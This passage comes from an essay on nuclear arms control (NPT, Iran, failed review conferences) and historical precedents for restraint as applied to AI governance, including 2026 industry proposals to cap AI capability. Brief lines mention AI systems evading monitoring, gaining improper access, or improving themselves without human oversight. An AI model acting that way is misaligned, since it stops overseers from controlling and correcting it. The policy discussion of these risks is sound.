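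China was the outside competitor here. American estimates put its arsenal at about 200 warheads in 2019 and about 600 by the mid-2020s, with 1,000 likely by 2030. The United States now wants talks that include China, and China replies that the countries with far larger arsenals should cut first. The Washington naval treaty of the 1920s had at least bound the three largest navies, and a limit on only two would have been hard to keep while the third built freely.

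Stockpiles of usable nuclear warheads have started to grow again. The Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (2026) reports findings for 2025 from SIPRI, a Swedish research institute. The total number of warheads probably still fell because states were dismantling retired ones, but the number in active stockpiles and the number deployed both rose.

None of this clearly breaks the vague duty in Article VI. Many non-nuclear states put their effort into a separate treaty, adopted in 2017, that bans nuclear weapons for everyone, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

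### Iran's standing in December 2026

Iran is still a party to the NPT, but inspectors cannot do most of their work there.

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit its uranium enrichment and accept closer inspection in return for sanctions relief. President Trump left the deal in 2018, and Iran then gradually exceeded its limits. By June 2025 it had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, has said that this could be enough for up to ten bombs, though it does not mean that Iran has one. Iran says its programme is peaceful. The IAEA and Western governments say Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003.

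On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its obligations. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day (Reuters, *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026), and the United States joined in. In July Iran suspended its cooperation with the agency. UN sanctions returned in September, and Iran said it would suspend a newer arrangement with the inspectors (Davenport, *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*, 2025). The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026 and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

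The board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, for the first time in twenty years. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026) attributes the referral to Iran's failure to cooperate with a long investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites. The vote was 23 to 3, with eight abstentions. Russia and China, which can veto any new measures in the Council, both voted against.

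Inspectors have not been inside the bombed sites since June 2025. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that in the quarter before the board's November meeting, inspectors visited only the undamaged Bushehr power station. The agency's guidelines call for checking highly enriched uranium every month, and by then nobody had checked Iran's for almost a year and a half. The agency does not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran told it about just before the first strikes.

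Iran told the agency in November that it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening to attack it again. It also promised to resume its safeguards obligations once conditions allowed, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). In September, members of Iran's parliament submitted a bill to leave the treaty, which would make Iran the second country to leave, but it had not become law by 23 November. *Fars* (2026), an item in the Russian parliament's newspaper, Parlamentskaya Gazeta, reports that the head of the Iranian parliament's security committee said members would pass a withdrawal bill quickly if the country's leaders decided on it.

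Iran's case can support opposite conclusions about the treaty. Iran came very close to a weapon while it was a member, but inspectors measured how close, and as far as anyone outside Iran knows it has not built one. The strikes wrecked its known enrichment plants. They also ended the monitoring of the uranium those plants had made, so governments now know less about the most dangerous part of the programme than they did before. Iran was already obstructing inspectors on other matters, and might have restricted them further even without the strikes.

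A former EU ambassador to the IAEA, writing for the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences, worries that if bombing is how the rules are enforced, other governments may decide that membership brings "obligations without protection". They may also remember that Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on its soil in return for assurances from Russia and others, and that Russia later invaded it. North Korea left the treaty, built a bomb and has not been attacked. But a government could equally notice that Iran got into trouble by approaching the threshold of building a weapon, and stay well away from it. Which conclusion a country draws will probably depend on how safe it already feels.

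### Three failed conferences in a row

The parties have held six review conferences since they made the treaty permanent. They agreed on a final document in 2000 and 2010. The 2005 conference broke down over procedure, though Johnson (2005), in *Politics and Protection*, blames a few states that wanted to keep their own nuclear options open. The 2015 conference failed over the weapons-free zone that the parties had endorsed as part of the 1995 bargain. The Arab states wanted a conference on the zone, and the United States, Britain and Canada objected to the text. The 2022 conference failed because Russia would not accept references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station.

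The 2026 conference opened in New York in late April and ended on 22 May. Its president, the Vietnamese diplomat Do Hung Viet, cut the draft from 13 pages to eight to find a text everyone could accept. He dropped paragraphs on North Korea and Zaporizhzhia, apparently to satisfy Russia. But *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its inspected facilities. Viet saw that he had no consensus and did not put the document forward.

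The five nuclear powers, who agreed on little else, worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what was removed or weakened between the first draft and the last, including the principle that the treaty's indefinite extension does not entitle the five to keep their weapons indefinitely. When non-nuclear states gave up the power to let the treaty lapse in 1995, they feared the five would do this.

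Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that a single regional dispute blocked agreement at each of the 2015, 2022 and 2026 conferences, and concludes that they should not focus on such disputes. Setting them aside might have produced an agreed document, but Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) doubts that it would have been so simple, because several other disputes were close to breaking out. Russia, China and Iran also blocked a last attempt to salvage an agreement on improving the review process.

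### Is the treaty failing?

Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". The American delegate said the conference might have made the review process irrelevant, though he blamed Iran. Those who think the treaty is in serious decline also point to the end of New START, China's build-up and inspectors' loss of access in Iran, and think each makes the others worse. A country that no longer expects disarmament, and doubts that inspections will protect it from attack, has fewer reasons to keep its own commitments under the treaty.

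The opposing view starts with the treaty's continuing legal force. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, pointed out on the day of the failure that every obligation under the treaty remained in force, although she also told members to take the three failures very seriously. Inspectors kept working as before in the rest of the world. *Three Strikes* (2026), from NTI, an American group that works to reduce nuclear risks, compares the conferences to the annual climate talks, which often end in weak agreements but keep governments reporting and talking to one another. It also warns that the treaty would be extraordinarily hard to rebuild if its members gave up on it.

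The lack of a final document is a poor measure of how well the treaty is working. Conferences failed to agree on a declaration during the Cold War too, and the parties could not agree on a review of the treaty's record even in 1995, when they extended it. The naval limits expired in December 1936, after talks broke down that year, but the NPT has no expiry date, so its limits stay in force even when its members fail to agree at the conferences held every five years. This also means that the nuclear powers lose almost nothing when a conference fails. They can strike a commitment out of a draft and leave without an agreement, and the other members will still be bound when the next conference meets in 2031.

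Better measures are whether members leave, whether inspectors can get in, and whether new countries start work on a bomb. No member has left since 2003. Iran is a serious gap in inspection, but it is one of more than 180 non-nuclear members. New programmes are the hardest to judge, because a government would hide one. However, the promise of American protection, which helped keep many allies non-nuclear, looks less certain in Europe than it did. By June 2026 ten NATO members, nine of them without nuclear weapons, were consulting France about support for its nuclear forces or had said they wanted to. So far the nine are looking for a second protector, which the NPT allows, and none has announced plans for its own bomb.

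## How these histories are used in arguments about AI

A common argument against holding back AI is that nobody can, because anyone who stops will lose to someone who carries on. People who favour restraint often answer by pointing to weapons that governments have given up, countries that decided against the nuclear bomb, and sometimes Japan's turn away from guns. This debate had been carried on in essays, but by late 2026 the leaders of AI companies had joined it and were proposing limits on their own work.

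### Giving up dangerous research

In April 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in Wired. He was worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, mainly because their products might copy themselves, so one accident or attack could spread without limit. Joy thought that fleeing into space would leave most people behind and that defensive shields would be at least as dangerous as the things they defended against. The only realistic choice he saw was "relinquishment", by which he meant limiting the most dangerous technologies by limiting the search for certain kinds of knowledge.

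Joy's main precedent was the American decision to give up biological weapons unilaterally. Such weapons take enormous effort to create but are easy to copy, so American research might eventually have armed rogue states and terrorists. The same reasoning fits advanced AI quite well, since training a model is very expensive and copying it costs almost nothing. But the United States had nuclear weapons to fall back on and wasn't selling biological weapons, whereas AI companies would be giving up their main product.

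Joy also cited the Biological Weapons Convention, although Yeltsin had admitted eight years earlier that the Soviet Union had broken it. The violation does little to weaken the American example, because the United States acted alone and doesn't seem to have lost much by it. It does count against relying on a treaty without inspectors, but Joy wanted verification on an unprecedented scale, which he expected to be harder than for nuclear weapons. Military nuclear work was fairly separate from civilian work, and it gave off radioactivity that others could measure. The new technologies were commercial, and companies would resist inspections that exposed their secrets. Joy therefore also wanted scientists to adopt a code like the Hippocratic oath and to report violations, even at great personal sacrifice.

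The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied that October in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000), calling the developments inevitable and preferring ethical guidelines and responsible oversight to relinquishment. If he was right about inevitability, relinquishment was pointless, so it matters whether people have ever turned down a technology that would have worked.

### Technologies that nobody built

Matthijs Maas, a researcher on law and AI, argues in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people have held back from developing powerful technologies more often than they remember. Histories cover terrible new weapons and broken treaties, but rarely give more than a footnote to a weapon that a committee rejected. When historians find such a case, they may assume that the technology could never have worked, and that the government would have raced to build it if it could. Maas thinks both habits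 make people too pessimistic about restraint.

The essay lists sixteen examples. Six are long delays. Weavers went without the flying shuttle for five thousand years, apparently because nobody thought of it, and England went without mechanised sawmills for centuries because people wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. The other ten are mostly projects that someone considered and dropped. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, but it was never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned "death dust", a radiological weapon. States undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them.

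Many of these cases don't involve anyone giving up a technology they wanted. Nobody refused the flying shuttle, and electric cars lost their early share of the American market because buyers came to prefer petrol cars. Nuclear-powered aircraft were expensive and dangerous. The abandoned nuclear weapons programmes are much better evidence of restraint, because the bomb plainly works and some of these governments badly wanted one. But several of them stopped under American pressure, so these cases also show how much restraint can depend on an enforcer.

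One of the sixteen is a "250-year Tokugawa Shogunate firearms ban", the only example Maas gives of government policy causing one of the long delays. But there was no such ban. The shogunate licensed guns, villagers kept a great many of them, and it was mainly the lords who stopped trying to get more and better ones. Scharre and Lamberth note that Japan never officially outlawed firearms, but they still count the country's "relinquishment" of them among the most successful weapons restrictions ever.

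Their comparison with England is more useful. In 1523 Henry VIII forbade anyone with an income below £100 a year to own a gun. Twenty years later, when England was at war with France, he let every male aged 16 or over have one. The shogunate did not have to choose between restricting guns and arming against a foreign power until the 1850s.

Maas's general claim that restraint is fairly common holds without this example, which is only one of sixteen cases. The nuclear programmes could support the claim almost by themselves. Losing the example matters more for the question of how long restraint can last, because nearly all the other deliberate cases date from the twentieth century and so cover only decades. The Japanese lords did give up an arms competition for generations, but under conditions that few other countries could copy.

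Restraint leaves few records, but so does successful cheating, so missing records can lead historians to overestimate restraint as well as underestimate it. If a Soviet scientist had not defected in 1989, the Biological Weapons Convention might still look like a much better precedent than it is. Maas's survey starts from technologies that people left alone. To find out how common restraint is, a historian would instead need to list technologies that looked attractive at the time, regardless of what happened next, and count how many of them people left alone.

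Maas also does not expect restraint on AI to be easy. Restraint was easier in the past when a technology took a long time to develop and earned nothing in the meantime, when a single institution controlled the work, or when the public disliked the technology. Maas found these conditions weak or absent for AI in 2022. The first has since weakened further, because companies now sell each generation of models while they build the next.

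### What makes rivals hold back

Scharre and Lamberth survey arms control from ancient rules against poisoned arrows to the modern ban on cluster bombs, and ask why some attempts work while most don't. The most important factor is how useful the weapon is. Governments weigh its usefulness against how horrible they think it is, and most successful bans cover weapons that armies can do without. Nuclear weapons are far more terrible than poison gas, but gas is the one most states have given up. Gas killed about 90,000 people in the First World War, less than 1% of the war's dead. By the Second, the main powers knew that gas would not win battles and that their enemies would retaliate with it.

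Governments that want a ban also need a clear limit, the practical ability to keep to it, and a way to see whether others do. It helps if only a few governments have to agree. Total bans on a weapon have usually held up better than rules about how to use it, which soldiers abandon under pressure. Legal force matters surprisingly little. Governments have broken binding treaties and kept informal understandings, and they hold back mostly because they expect the other side to respond in kind.

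Clear lines are especially hard to draw around a technology that is still changing. In 1899 European governments banned projectiles that spread poison gas. In April 1915 German troops near Ypres opened 5,730 canisters of chlorine by hand and let the wind carry the gas to the French lines. Germany argued that this was legal because it had used no projectiles. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that early bans are more likely to work if they prohibit a purpose, such as blinding people permanently, than if they depend on technical details.

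Their own subject is military AI, which they compare to electricity or the internal combustion engine. Promising to use no AI in war would be like promising in the late nineteenth century to use no industry, though they think governments could agree to ban particular uses. Their criteria look discouraging for a limit on the most advanced models in general, because governments expect such models to be extremely useful and disagree about how dangerous they are. This could change if governments came to fear losing control of the models, since a weapon that might harm its owner is worth less.

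### Which older technology AI resembles

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND study, compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. People were already drawing on all four in arguments about AI. Sam Altman, for example, had suggested an international body for AI like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Nuclear controls work largely because they apply to physical things such as uranium, test explosions and missiles. The end products of AI development are digital, like encryption software. The American government tried for years to restrict the export of such software and failed because anyone could copy it and free-speech law protected people who published it. Vermeer calls this a cautionary tale and warns against any policy that relies mainly on stopping the spread of software or model weights (the numbers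 that make up a trained model).

The best example of a voluntary pause comes from genetic engineering. In the 1970s biologists stopped certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because they feared creating microbes that could cause cancer. University and industry laboratories all observed the pause. In 1975 about 140 people, including five Soviet scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed on restrictions under which the work could continue. The researchers were a fairly small group who agreed on what the danger was, and they expected to resume soon. The later debate over editing the genes of human embryos involved more people and more money, and it raised ethical as well as technical questions. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first gene-edited babies, and he was later sentenced to three years in prison.

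AI has had its own failed moratorium. An open letter in March 2023 asked developers to pause work on the largest models. According to Vermeer, developers promptly ignored it, including many who had written or signed it.

Vermeer's advice depends on what AI turns out to be. If dangerous AI requires scarce equipment that inspectors can track, an agency like the IAEA might suit it. If people can build it cheaply on ordinary computers, aggressive controls could fail, as they did with encryption, and also damage the economy. In late 2026, AI partly fits both descriptions. Training a leading model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, but the finished model is a file that can be copied. A government can therefore control a model much more easily before it is trained than after someone has published it.

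### When a successful freeze could be worse

A permanent restraint raises a further difficulty. Assadi measures how tractable value erosion is by how much the best achievable effort would reduce it:

$$\text{tractability} = P(\text{value erosion}) - P(\text{value erosion} \mid \text{an effort to stop it})$$

Assadi suspects that trying to prevent value erosion would make little difference compared with working on more immediate risks. Value erosion is most worrying if competition shapes history more than anyone's decisions do. But in that case, a decision to prevent it probably won't achieve much either.

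The effort could also do harm, because a world government, the most obvious way to stop competition, might become a tyranny. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks a worldwide totalitarian state could be unusually stable. Its rulers would see no better way of life abroad, and their economy could stagnate without falling behind anyone. To use invented numbers, if the best effort cut the chance of value erosion from 20% to 18% but raised the chance of permanent tyranny by three percentage points, it would make the future worse, assuming the two outcomes are equally bad.

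In Tokugawa Japan, guns hardly changed for two hundred years, and almost nobody suffered for it until Perry arrived with better ones. A worldwide freeze would have no outside competitor to break it, which is what its supporters want, but there would also be no outsiders whose progress showed what the freeze had prevented. Assadi thinks agreements between separate states may be more promising than a world government. The main proposals of 2025 and 2026 are for such agreements or weaker measures.

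### The restraints on offer

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) describes voluntary standards that include independent audits and protections against AI systems gaining access they should not have. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls and oversight by their own boards.

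*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." None of the reported terms stops a company from building whatever its rivals build, so the accord is not a freeze and is more like nuclear safeguards without a ban on bombs. The auditors could still be useful if a limit came later. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to give the accord legal force.

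On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, asked AI companies to agree on how far their systems may exceed human ability. Developers would need safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and as people become more capable (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*), so the plan resembles the ten-year break in battleship building more than a permanent ban. Altman and Brockman argue that developers might be unable to control an AI far beyond their understanding, even if it had exactly the goals they intended.

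A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that has long warned about superintelligence, goes much further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would cap the computation used in any training run, track AI chips and forbid research that leads towards superintelligence. The paper acknowledges that the political will for this does not yet exist.

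Export controls on chips are already in force, and they don't require China's consent. In 2020 the United States cut the Chinese company Huawei off from advanced chips made in Taiwan by restricting the use of American equipment to make them. It extended its controls to chips used for training AI in 2022 and tightened them in 2023. But in December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful chip but not its best, to approved Chinese customers, with the American government taking 25% of the revenue. British officials in the 1820s similarly let some machines through while holding back the most advanced. Scharre and Lamberth warned in 2022 that export controls can push the excluded country to develop its own industry, as the British ban did in Belgium.

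### Perplexity as a yardstick

A limit on ability needs a way of measuring it. On 22 November, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had suggested one. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. In the first and largest stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text, and perplexity measures how well it does so. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the piece that actually came next, then over $N$ pieces

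$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{loss}}$$

A model that always gave the right piece a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. A lower perplexity means better predictions. Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would adopt common limits based on this and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

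Anthropic's chief science officer responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own figures, but set out three drawbacks. Loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later training stage that teaches it to solve problems and write code. Companies can shift the measured loss by changing how they train a model or format the test. A limit on loss would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

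OpenAI's own models illustrate the first drawback. The capability index in the table combines results from many tests.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but differ by more than 15 points in ability. GPT-4.5 has a better loss than GPT-4o, o1 and o3, but scores lower on ability than o1 and o3. A loss limit of 0.9 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including overall capability, how well a model can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

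### Rivals outside the agreement

Tokugawa Japan had more than two centuries before an outside competitor forced it to change its policies. The leading American AI companies already have competitors in China, such as Moonshot. Its Kimi models are open-weight, so anyone can download, run and modify them.

An American pause would not necessarily give Moonshot the lead, because followers learn a lot from leaders and might slow down without them. But an agreement among American companies would not bind Moonshot, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Trump has used the rivalry with China as a reason to do less. Fortune (2026) reports that in May he cancelled a signing event for an order on AI because of the order's wording, saying "We're leading China, we're leading everybody", and that nothing should get in the way of that lead. He later signed a version that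 made cooperation voluntary.

A treaty that included China would cover Moonshot, but each side would still have to worry about the other cheating. Italy gained some armour by building cruisers over the treaty weight limit, but the gain from cheating on an AI treaty could grow over time. If AI systems do more and more of the research on their successors, a developer that secretly kept going for a few months could use its lead to get further ahead. Kaplan says limits on AI should prevent this kind of self-improvement without human oversight, but the prospect of it would also give developers a strong reason to break those limits.

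### What an inspector could check

Large data centres are fairly easy to find, just as naval attachés could see a battleship under construction, and inspectors could count the chips inside. This makes a cap on training look feasible. What a company does with its chips is harder to check, as the true weight of a cruiser was. A dangerous model and a harmless one can run on the same machines, and Scharre and Lamberth point out that a state could update its software after the inspectors left. They suggest continuous monitoring or building checks into the hardware, both of which would need new technology. Better methods also keep reducing the computation that a given ability requires, so a cap that is strict enough this year may be too loose in a few years.

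Inspection would also reveal secrets. Pachocki writes that OpenAI hesitated to publish its perplexity figures because they show competitors where it stands, but published them because shared safety measures seemed more urgent. This is a mild form of the private information problem that Assadi takes from Fearon. A loss figure reveals far less than the training code would, but it also proves less. Each company calculates its loss with its own software, so outsiders can compare how fast the figures fall but not the figures themselves. An auditor would need a common test and access to the models before release.

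### Whether a slowdown would pay the leaders

The Tokugawa controls and the NPT both served the parties best able to overturn them, and a limit on AI might too. The leading companies could keep selling their current models while spending less on training new ones. If the limit came with licences for large training runs, it would also keep newcomers out. A limit on ability alone would instead help smaller rivals, because they could catch up while the leaders were held at the limit.

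If the leading AI companies agreed to slow down, customers might challenge the agreement in court as illegal collusion. Scholars who describe the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a cartel make a similar charge against the states with nuclear weapons.

The companies give other reasons for wanting limits. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control over the future, and Kaplan cites uncertainty about whether AI systems will have the goals their makers intend. The companies could also have a commercial motive, just as the superpowers both feared nuclear war and benefited from the NPT. Public statements in favour of slowing down are weak evidence of a cartel, since a real one would presumably prefer to keep quiet. A better test of the companies' motives will be whether they accept a limit that makes them lose their lead.

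Even the possibility of a lawsuit makes cooperation between companies riskier. The naval treaties and the NPT were agreements between governments, so no court could treat them as price-fixing. Companies that want to limit each other may need a government to impose the limits.

### Where the competition would go instead

After 1922, navies that could not build battleships built cruisers instead. Ivanov's November 2026 post, *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to estimate how much AI progress would similarly continue despite a limit on perplexity. Among open-weight models trained to reason step by step, ability rose even when the underlying model's perplexity stayed the same, about 52% as fast as it did among the best open-weight models overall (plausible range 35% to 75%).

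If the same were true of the leading closed models, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Models that would have gained 10 points on a capability index in a year would still gain about 5. Ivanov is unsure whether the result transfers, especially to a world with a limit in force. It might well underestimate how much progress would continue under a limit, because the companies in the data were free to improve pretraining too, whereas under a limit they would move their money and best researchers to whatever remained legal.

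Slowing AI to half speed could still be worthwhile. The naval treaties did not end competition at sea, but they prevented a great deal of warship building for fifteen years. However, if Kaplan is right that reinforcement learning is the more dangerous path, the limit would make AI riskier while slowing it down. It would then need to cover later training as well, where there is no single number to limit.

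### The limits of analogy

All these comparisons rest on a small number of cases, most of them used because they are famous, which is a poor way to choose evidence. The Japanese case became famous through a book that got its central claim wrong. Even where the facts are well established, nobody knows how many countries would have built the bomb without the NPT, or how many battleships Congress would have paid for without the naval treaties, so these cases can be used to support almost any lesson.

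AI also moves much faster. Parliament lifted the ban on artisans leaving Britain 19 years before it lifted the ban on exporting machines. Scharre and Lamberth list 17 years between 1874 and 1938 in which the leading powers met to discuss arms control, often with little result. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and, eleven months later, o3, which scored 22 points higher on the capability index. An AI treaty that took as long to negotiate as the NPT would probably describe technology that no longer existed by the time it was finished.

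Vermeer accepts much of this, and quotes Maas's remark that "half the lessons from history are wrong, but we don't know which half". But Vermeer replies that policymakers must decide on something, so they have to apply the lessons they can and be ready to adapt. Doing nothing about AI is also a decision, and the people who defend it usually rely on a precedent too. The claim that nobody can hold back a useful technology is itself a generalisation from history, often supported by the example of the popes' ban on crossbows, which Innocent II repeated in 1139 and which European armies were ignoring by the end of the century.
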